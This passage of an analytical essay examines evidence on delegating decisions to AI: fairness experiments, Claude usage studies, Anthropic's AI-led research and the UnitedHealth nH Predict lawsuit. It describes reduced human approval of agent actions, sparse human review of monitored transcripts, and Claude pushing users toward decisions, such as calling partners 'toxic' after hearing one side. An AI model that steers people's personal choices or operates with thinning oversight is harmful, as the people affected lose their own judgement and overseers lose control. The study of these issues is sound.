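When people notice bias, they tend to disapprove of a company that accepts it for the sake of accuracy. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 British participants read about a company choosing between two ways to set up its hiring AI. One was very accurate at spotting good CVs but favoured men over equally skilled women, and the other was less accurate but treated them equally.

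Participants who read that the company had chosen the biased option condemned it more than those who read that it had chosen the fair one (2.6 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale) and praised it less (1.7 against 2.3). These feelings made them more inclined to criticise the company to others. All the averages are near the bottom of the scale, so neither choice provoked a strong reaction. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues ran a similar experiment about dismissals. They also ran one that varied how much accuracy the fair system gave up, and found that approval of fairness depended on the size of that loss.

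The company used AI in every version, so participants never said whether they would have preferred a person. The results suggest that an employer already committed to AI has a reason to make it fair, but they don't show that fairness would persuade an employer or the public to accept AI.

People also disagree about what a fair system would do. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared reactions to "affirmative" algorithms, which are meant to help marginalised groups, with reactions to fair and discriminatory ones. Liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. Part of the disagreement was over who, if anyone, is marginalised. A developer who corrects a system to satisfy one group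 may give another group a new reason to object, so the fairness objection will not disappear as easily as premise 1 implies.

### How cheaply a system's fairness score can improve

Anthropic's 2023 study shows how a developer might answer such objections with a number. Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to write questions that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer a job, grant parole or approve an organ transplant. They kept 70 questions in which "yes" was the better outcome for that person. They then varied only the person's age (nine values), gender (three) and race (five), which made 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in all.

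For each version, they recorded the probability *p* that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. A group's discrimination score is the difference between its log odds and those for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means equal treatment. A score of 1 means the group would have a 73% chance of a "yes" if the white man had a 50% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial and gender differences were smaller when the question implied race and gender through a name instead of stating them. Emotional wording made the differences larger, which is a problem if caseworkers write their own questions.

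Adding a few sentences to the question removed most of the discrimination. Two of the most successful additions were a statement that discrimination was illegal and an instruction to ignore demographic details included only because of a technical quirk. Each cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to about 54%. The new answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer. But the questions had no correct answers, so this correlation doesn't show that either set of decisions was good.

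Anthropic has replaced Claude 2.0 many times since, so the scores shouldn't be taken to describe current models. It is more relevant here that the remedy is easy to apply. If a paragraph of instructions can bring a fairness score close to zero, an institution can answer the most familiar objection to its system with very little effort. Powles and Nissenbaum's worry that work on bias lends a system authority then seems fairly realistic.

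Tamkin and colleagues warn against treating good scores as permission for high-stakes use, partly because of what they did not test. They had the model judge people from a paragraph of text, while a real decision might involve a long CV or a medical file. They covered race, gender and age, but not income, health or religion, and they did not look at combinations such as older Black women. They also measured the model's answers, not what a person would do after reading them. Because of automation bias, they don't consider a human adviser alongside the model a sufficient safeguard.

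Combinations of groups can hide a lot. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, describe how a system can pass a test on each characteristic separately and still fail people at the intersection. Suppose screening software selects applicants for interview as follows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Darker-skinned men | 30 | 21 (70%) |
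| Lighter-skinned women | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Darker-skinned women | 20 | 4 (20%) |

Half of the men and half of the women get an interview, as do half of the lighter-skinned and half of the darker-skinned applicants. An audit that checked gender and skin tone separately would find nothing wrong. Checking every combination of traits is rarely practical, because each added trait multiplies the number of groups, and the groups soon contain too few people to compare.

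### Whether distrust is what holds back automation

Buyl and De Bie also come close to premise 1. They argue that full automation of high-risk decisions in areas such as policing or recruitment is unrealistic to expect, because people don't trust AI systems to be accurate and fair enough. If this distrust is the main obstacle, better systems should gradually remove it.

Perceived unfairness is probably only one obstacle to handing decisions to AI. Most participants in the first hiring experiment thought the AI was more impartial than the manager but still wanted the manager to decide. Some of their resistance had to do with losing the chance to win someone over, and a fairer system would reduce that chance further.

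Buyl and De Bie doubt that technical work could ever guarantee fairness. Developers can only correct the biases they have thought of, and the rest tend to surface through complaints. They quote a technology worker who said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". If people are less outraged by algorithms than by prejudiced managers, fewer of them will complain, and this way of finding faults will work less well just when institutions have come to depend on it.

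A person who makes the final decision may also add bias. Buyl and De Bie cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants saw an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk before giving their own. On average, they rated Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had, and white defendants as less risky. Recruiters who overrode accurate advice gave a manager a reason to remove them, and a court administrator who cares about defendants might likewise want to remove reviewers who make decisions less fair. So fairness could increase delegation even if no one trusts AI completely, since an administrator only has to trust it more than the staff.

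### What benefit claimants would accept

A slow decision can leave a benefit claimant without money for weeks, and a wrong one for much longer. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) measured how people weigh speed against accuracy in these decisions. The 987 Americans surveyed matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and about 20% were claiming welfare benefits.

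Participants considered an application that a public servant would decide in eight weeks. An AI program would decide it one to six weeks sooner, but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percentage points more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error rate, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

For the 506 people who answered from their own position, a decision one week faster made up for about 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. Among 1,000 people entitled to a benefit, that would be 24 more wrongful refusals for each week saved. This trade-off between speed and accuracy doesn't mean that most people would choose the AI on those terms.

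In all 36 combinations, benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on average. Dong and colleagues asked the remaining participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be.

They then repeated the study with 1,462 people in Britain, nearly half of whom received Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. This time participants earned 3p for every guess that came within 5 points of the other group's average.

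| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' willingness, compared with non-claimants' | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Non-claimants' error when predicting claimants | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' error when predicting non-claimants | −4.8 | −0.9 |

The −0.9 could be due to chance, so British claimants seem to have understood non-claimants quite well. Non-claimants' errors were nearly as large as the real difference between the groups, or larger, so they assumed that claimants felt much as they did. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a current claimant, made no detectable difference to their guesses.

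This matters for premises 3 and 4 because the people who set up a benefits system are mostly not claimants. A minister who consults a representative poll will mostly hear from people who will never use the system. An official who asks herself what claimants would want is likely to make the same mistake as the non-claimants in the study and hand over more to AI than claimants would like. Good intentions and a small financial reward did not correct the error, so it is safer to ask claimants directly.

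The gap of six points out of 100 is modest, and many claimants must be keener on AI than the average non-claimant. Both groups also became more willing to use the AI as its error rate fell. Claimants as well as officials might therefore accept better systems, which would leave fewer people subject to a decision process they would have refused.

However, when the British participants considered an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their average answer was 45, slightly favoring the public servant. None of the combinations included an AI that made fewer mistakes than a person, which is the case the argument about better AI depends on. The surveys date from February and September 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the average may have changed since.

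Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed this but were no more willing than the others to let the AI decide. An appeal may still be valuable to someone whose claim the AI rejects, but a government can't assume that offering one will make claimants accept the AI. Their acceptance matters to the government too, because participants said the combinations they liked least would also reduce their trust in the government the most.

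### Stated preferences and real choices

Nobody in these studies gained or lost a job, loan or benefit because of their answers, and real choices could favour AI more or less than those answers did. An applicant who says she would rather meet a manager might choose an AI interview if it were available tonight and the manager were busy for two weeks. A traveller who says he trusts the machine might queue for an officer if his passport is damaged.

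Actual choices would be better evidence of what people do, but they would also need careful interpretation. If the applicant chooses tonight's interview, she may simply need the work. Her choice would be clearer evidence of her attitude to AI if both interviews were available at the same time and gave her the same chance of the job.

According to the head of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, most people still don't know how much machines are used to make decisions about them.

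## Usage records and field studies of deployed systems

Usage records can show what people hand over to AI systems. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and has an interest in making it look good. These records mostly cover people who hand over their own decisions or work, so they are more relevant to premise 2 than to premises 3 and 4.

### Chatbot users who hand over personal decisions

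Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for signs of disempowerment. On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which takes three forms:

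- *Reality distortion potential* means that the AI could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot or makes up information.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* means that the user asks the AI to settle moral questions. A moderate case might include "tell me if I'm a good person", and in a severe case the user does this systematically.
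- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on her values. In a moderate case she hands over some significant but isolated decisions, and in a severe case many decisions in different parts of her life.

Action distortion potential comes closest to delegation, and it can be present even when all of Claude's advice is sensible. For example, a woman who asks Claude at every step whether to leave her husband, and does what it tells her, has handed over the decision. A better model would therefore not automatically reduce this kind of potential.

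A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the person's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a mild case as moderate counts as agreement. Some of the main results also depend on where "moderate" begins. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

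| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had taken an action out of line with her values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
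| The same, software development | under 1% |

The second and third rows show what Sharma and colleagues call *actualized* distortion. They could detect it only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by writing "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message Claude had drafted. Someone who regretted a break-up a month later would not appear in the data, so the true rates are probably higher.

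Severe cases are a small share of all use, though Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The 8% figure is more relevant to delegation. The overall average is lower because software development made up about 40% of use, and programmers seldom ask Claude to settle questions about their values. When people do bring a personal decision to a chatbot, handing over a significant part of it is not especially unusual.

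Users generally asked for complete messages, with requests like "what should I say" and "give me the script". They received them, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to use them with little or no change. Few pushed back. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory puzzles, people who accepted wrong answers wanted the right one and could have worked it out. But people deciding whether to forgive a friend can't look up the right answer, which makes it harder for them to notice that the chatbot's answer isn't their own.

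Many of these decisions also affected someone else. The most common subject of reality distortion potential was what other people were thinking or feeling, and the most common subject of value judgement distortion potential was the people in users' lives. In some conversations Claude labelled a partner "narcissistic" or "toxic" after hearing one side, and the user ended the relationship because of it. The partner probably never learned that an AI system was involved and had no chance to respond. This is technically *unconsented delegation*, but the partner has much weaker grounds for complaint than a job applicant does, because people may leave a partner for any reason and don't need the partner's permission to take advice.

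Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs, often the user's own statement of regret, that the user had acted or judged against their own values. High satisfaction therefore can't show that delegation is going well, since a user who is still misled has no reason to complain.

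Developers often train models on human preferences, so future models could learn to encourage deference because users like it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts and a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would probably like them. Selecting the replies it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies from Claude by much.

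Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the study covers only Claude, with Claude models classifying the conversations. The results are unflattering to the company, which makes deliberate understatement less likely. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies can run the same analysis, but outsiders can't repeat it on Anthropic's private conversations.

### Whether chatbot users are deferring more

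Data from a single week in December can't show whether people defer more as models improve. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

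The sharp increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Premise 2 predicts that deference will increase when models improve, but Sharma and colleagues decline to conclude that the new models caused the increase. It took several months, whereas a new model should have had most of its effect soon after its release. People also talked to Claude more about relationships and other high-risk subjects, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

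The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations involve heavy deference and 400 are complaints that Claude failed at a simple task. If a better model prevents 200 of those complaints, the share involving heavy deference rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though nobody defers more than before. The trend is weak evidence for premise 2, and a study that followed the same users from one model to the next would be much stronger.

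### Programmers who stop approving each step

Anthropic can follow the same accounts over time in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
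|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic explains the two increases by saying that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. If so, they are checking differently rather than less, and premise 2 is too simple.

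The reasons people gave for interrupting offer some support for this. The most common, in 32% of interruptions, was to correct Claude or supply technical information it lacked. But 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had got enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more of their input. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't establish that they catch more of Claude's mistakes.

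Growing trust is the most natural explanation for the rise in automatic approval, but the doubling probably overstates how much the average user changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Users that keen may have trusted Claude from the start, while people who found it unreliable would have stopped using it long before then. Some users probably just took a while to find the setting.

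A second measurement helps separate trust from capability. Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, it rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth and continued during periods when the model hadn't changed. If turn length depended only on the model's capability, it would have jumped with each better model and stayed level in between. Something else must have been changing, such as users' trust, the difficulty of the tasks they set or the rest of the software.

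This inference could be wrong. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, which would smooth out some of the jumps, and Anthropic's seven-day averages would smooth them a little more. The pattern also appears only in the longest turns. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. But if Anthropic is right that people let its models do less than the models can, delegation could keep growing for some time even if AI stopped improving.

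The closest match to premise 2 comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions may be entirely sensible, since a better agent needs less correction. The figures don't include how many errors staff missed, which Anthropic would need to know to identify over-reliance. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded.

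Later data will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has changed the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several individual and team plans have run in auto mode since 14 August 2026 unless the user had chosen a different setting. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier screens Claude's actions. Users on these plans who never open the settings now hand over approvals without deciding to. Large corporate customers still have to opt in, which gives their administrators time to review the change.

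Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People are therefore least involved in the work that is hardest to check. Claude made these estimates and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though, and almost half of the sample was in software engineering.

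Watching an agent and stepping in when needed works fairly well for software, because a programmer can run the code, see it fail and undo the change. A benefits office can't test a refusal this way. If its staff stopped approving each decision and stepped in only when something went wrong, they would mostly rely on claimants to report mistakes, and the claimants would be without money in the meantime. Anthropic accepts that checking may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, and suggests that trust could grow more slowly in those fields as a result.

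### A company that delegates research to its own model

AI developers have also started to delegate AI development to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads" a task, doing most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

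IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If the rating model habitually exaggerated AI's contribution, the figure would be too high. That habit would be less likely to produce the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided the model judged the February work in the same way.

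Whether "leading" a task amounts to delegation depends on how closely the supervisor checks the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures for Anthropic's central monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a person. Employees also supervise their own agents, so people read other transcripts besides these 50.

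Employees seem to spend a lot of time on that supervision. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers a study in which Anthropic found that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. So people still make many of the decisions, but such long waits are also a constant temptation to require fewer approvals. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human code review has become the constraint on the company's output. Anthropic is thus an early case of the shortage of human checking that Catalini and colleagues predict for the whole economy.

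METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in May to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and Anthropic's framing, and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. METR then did its own study, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and published it in November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

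Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty about both figures. In informal polls on Slack, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. One person's speed is not the same as a company's progress, but the gap is a reason for caution about any measure of AI's contribution that relies on users' impressions.

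METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. This fits the figure of over 90% for collaboration or more better than it fits the claim that Anthropic has delegated a quarter of its research to AI. METR did not independently confirm the 26% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published version, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic probably delegates far more than it did in early 2026, but the exact share is uncertain.

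Anthropic decides how to do its own research, though everyone subject to the resulting models has to live with the consequences. The company acknowledges that AI-led development could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Still, it would be a stretch to treat this like the delegation of a benefit claim, because Claude isn't deciding any particular person's case. Car factories also choose their production methods without a customer vote. The objection to AI-led development is better put as a demand for public regulation than as a complaint about missing consent.

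### Doctors and judges

Evidence on professionals who use AI to decide about other people has to come from hospitals, courts and offices, whose records are harder to interpret than a log of approvals. The clearest field result, which Bengio and colleagues cite, is a drop of about 6% in unaided tumour detection among endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera.

A hospital's patients, workload and staff can also change over several months, so the AI may not have caused a drop like this. The drop also doesn't show that patients were worse off while the AI was running, since a doctor with a good system may find more tumours than she ever found alone. Sharma and colleagues distinguish between skills people still need and skills they can do without because something else reliably does the job, as when sailors who have GPS forget how to navigate by the stars. A doctor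 who has to catch the AI's mistakes still needs her skill, and her patient is unlikely to know if she has lost it.

Researchers can look for delegation in courts by comparing a judge's ruling with the risk score she saw, but agreement alone doesn't show that she delegated the decision. She may have read the whole file and reached the same view as the software. A better method is to compare defendants who are almost identical but whom the software labels differently. Suppose it labels everyone with a score of 50 or more "high risk". If judges jail 30% of defendants who score 49 and 45% of those who score 50, the label itself probably changed about 15 decisions in every 100 near the cutoff.

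It is harder to tell whether judges are right to override a score. If a judge jails someone whom the software would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. Researchers can get round this when a court assigns cases at random. Imagine two judges with 1,000 similar defendants each, all of whom the software recommends for release:

| | Jailed against the recommendation | Released | Released and reoffended |
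|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 900 | 120 |
| Judge B | 200 | 800 | 100 |

Judge B jailed 100 more people, and 20 fewer reoffended. So roughly 20 of those 100 would have reoffended, and jailing the other 80 prevented no crime. If 40 of the 100 defendants the software ranked next-riskiest would have reoffended, Judge B was worse than the software at choosing whom to detain. If only 10 would have, she chose better by using information the software lacked.

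Even this comparison counts only reoffending. A judge might release a high-risk defendant because he is the only person looking after a small child, or jail a low-risk one because he has threatened a witness. Both decisions would look like errors in the figures if nothing further happened. A court that used override rates to decide whether it still needed its judges would also have to read the judges' reasons for overriding.

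It is hard to tell from usage records whether a better score leads judges to defer more, because courts usually introduce new software together with new training, new forms and sometimes a new law. If overrides then become rarer, judges may trust the score more, or they may have to write a longer explanation whenever they disagree with it.

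## Cases where institutions handed over decisions without asking those affected

Usage records show how often people accept an AI system's output, but seldom what their employer told them to do with it. Lawsuits can reveal those instructions, because a court can make an institution disclose its training manuals, staff targets and internal emails. But much of what the parties file is allegation, and a case can take years to produce findings of fact.

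In several such lawsuits, patients say that some American health insurers have let software decide whether to pay for care their doctors ordered.

### UnitedHealth and the length of a nursing stay

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover and the government pays most of the bill.

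Gene Lokken was 91 and had a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealthcare when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family appealed without success and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and others sued UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company.

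*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is about nH Predict, a program that belongs to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that this estimate in effect determines when UnitedHealth stops paying. UnitedHealth Group denies this, most recently in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and gives its own account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

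| | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only physicians can refuse coverage, and they don't rely on nH Predict |
| Whether staff can depart from the estimate | Targets keep stays within 1% of it, and staff who depart from it face discipline or dismissal | Denies this |
| What patients learn | They rarely see the program's reports, and staff refuse requests for them as proprietary | Denies this, and says the program gives patients and families information |
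| Purpose | To save on care and on doctors' time | Denies this, and says the program helps people plan for discharge |

No court has yet found which account is right.

The plaintiffs take the 1% target from reporting by the health news site STAT. If the target existed, it must have applied to an average over many patients, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Across 100 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, the target would allow 20 extra days in total. If five of them each needed ten more days than predicted, staff would have to cut a total of at least 30 days from the other 95 patients' predicted stays.

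A target like this would also make it hard to tell whether the program was accurate. When an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients leave that day because they can't afford to stay, and the prediction looks correct. If these shortened stays entered the database of past patients, the program's later estimates would be too short as well.

Even by UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict has some influence on coverage. The company's care coordinators use it to help choose when to review a patient's stay, though UnitedHealth says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. The roughly 2,000 coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. When they can't tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians.

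Those dates matter because each review is an opportunity to end coverage. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of ending coverage wrongly. A patient who has four reviews during her stay then runs a risk of about 19%. A program that scheduled reviews earlier or more often could therefore increase the number of wrongful refusals even if no medical director looked at its estimates. Whether this would count as delegation depends mainly on how thoroughly the medical directors examine the cases that reach them.

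### What the patients had agreed to

Unlike most *decision subjects*, UnitedHealth's members had a contract specifying that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that UnitedHealth would use nH Predict instead.

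If this is what happened, the members got a different decision-maker from the one they consented to. That gives them a stronger complaint than a job applicant screened out by software, since the employer never promised her that a person would read her application.

Members also learn little when they must decide whether to appeal. A patient whose coverage is ending gets a standard notice and, according to UnitedHealth, gets the detailed explanation only if she appeals. This would be a problem even if a doctor had made the decision, but it would make it especially hard for her to notice if a program had.

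### What the court will decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and the duty of good faith implied in it. The main question now is whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would make the decisions.

Whether UnitedHealth broke its promise depends mainly on who made the decisions, not on how accurate nH Predict was. UnitedHealth may have broken it by letting the program decide, even if the program was always right, but a badly inaccurate program would not breach it if medical directors made every refusal themselves. Estlund draws a similar distinction between being right and being entitled to decide when he asks an expert what makes him boss.

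The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce much of the evidence that could settle who decided. This includes documents about:

- how naviHealth developed nH Predict, and whether it designed the program to supplant doctors' decisions
- what UnitedHealth expected to save on care after hospital by buying naviHealth, for which it paid $2.5 billion in 2020
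- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about that care
- how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw the program.

UnitedHealth does not have to produce the data, rules or source code for nH Predict, so the case may establish who made the decisions but not how good the program's estimates were. The court also left for later in the case whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

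The closest thing to an official finding is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which the court cites. According to the report, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so any of them could have caused the increase.

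Comparing types of facility could help separate these causes. UnitedHealth says naviHealth also reviews stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and that it doesn't use nH Predict there. If refusals rose just as much at those hospitals, the software probably wasn't the main reason, but if they rose only at skilled nursing facilities, the plaintiffs' case would look much stronger. The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce documents about its policies at the facilities that don't use the program.

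Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. She gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat it as a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. Both dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September she extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents customers from suing over prices they paid under rates filed with a regulator.

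### Why "90%" is not an error rate

The best-known claim in the lawsuit is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth knows it. Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs explain that this is a reversal rate, meaning they believe over 90% of refusals are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before a judge. They say this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they don't have first-hand knowledge, and UnitedHealth denies it.

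A reversal rate covers only the refusals that somebody appealed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would be two appeals and probably two reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 998, which could all be right or all be wrong.

The 0.2% figure is also unreliable, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for prior authorisation (approval in advance) in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The table shows what each pair of figures would imply about 1,000 refusals if every appeal were decided correctly.

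| | 0.2% appeal, 90% succeed | 12% appeal, 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2 | 120 |
| Successful appeals (average) | 1.8 | 96 |
| Refusals nobody re-examined | 998 | 880 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong refusals | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share of wrong refusals | nearly 100% | 97.6% |

Even the better figures leave the share of refusals that were wrong almost entirely uncertain. The patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, so a smaller share of the other refusals would be wrong. But the sickest patients, and those without relatives to help them, may be the least able to appeal, which would make the true share higher.

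Counting the wrong refusals would still not give nH Predict's error rate. The count would leave out patients whose coverage continued, and it would measure UnitedHealth's final decisions, which the company says its doctors made without the program. Some refusals are also reasonable on the evidence available, and are overturned on appeal only because the patient's doctor then sends a missing record. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* cautions that reversals on appeal don't match a statistical error rate.

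An audit could estimate fairly cheaply what share of refusals were wrong. Independent doctors could re-examine 400 refusals chosen at random, whether or not the patients had appealed. If they judged 120 wrong, the true share would probably be between 25% and 35%. They could also compare the program's estimates with how long each patient needed care, rather than how long the insurer paid for it.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators looked at refusals of skilled nursing care handled by naviHealth and found that Medicare Advantage plans had reversed 97% of those that patients appealed. An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal that patients appeal has good reason to suspect that some of the unappealed ones were also wrong, though it can't tell how many.

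### When a wrongful refusal saves money

Premise 1 assumes that mistakes cost the decision-maker something, but a wrongful refusal can save an insurer money.

In an invented case, a wrongful refusal costs the patient $10,000 and saves the insurer $5,000. Patients appeal 12% of these refusals and win 80% of the appeals, and each appeal costs the insurer $1,000 to handle. On average, the insurer keeps $4,520 of the $5,000 and spends $120 on appeals, so it gains $4,400 from each wrongful refusal.

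The insurer's share of the harm, *s*, is therefore −0.44 in the condition for delegating, (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴴ)*sL* < *c*. It is negative because the insurer gains when the patient loses. Suppose human reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of patients, and either of two programs would save $100 per case in staff time.

| | Wrongful refusals | Change in refusal savings, per case | Total gain from delegating, per case |
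|---|---|---|---|
| Worse program | 15% | +$220 | +$320 |
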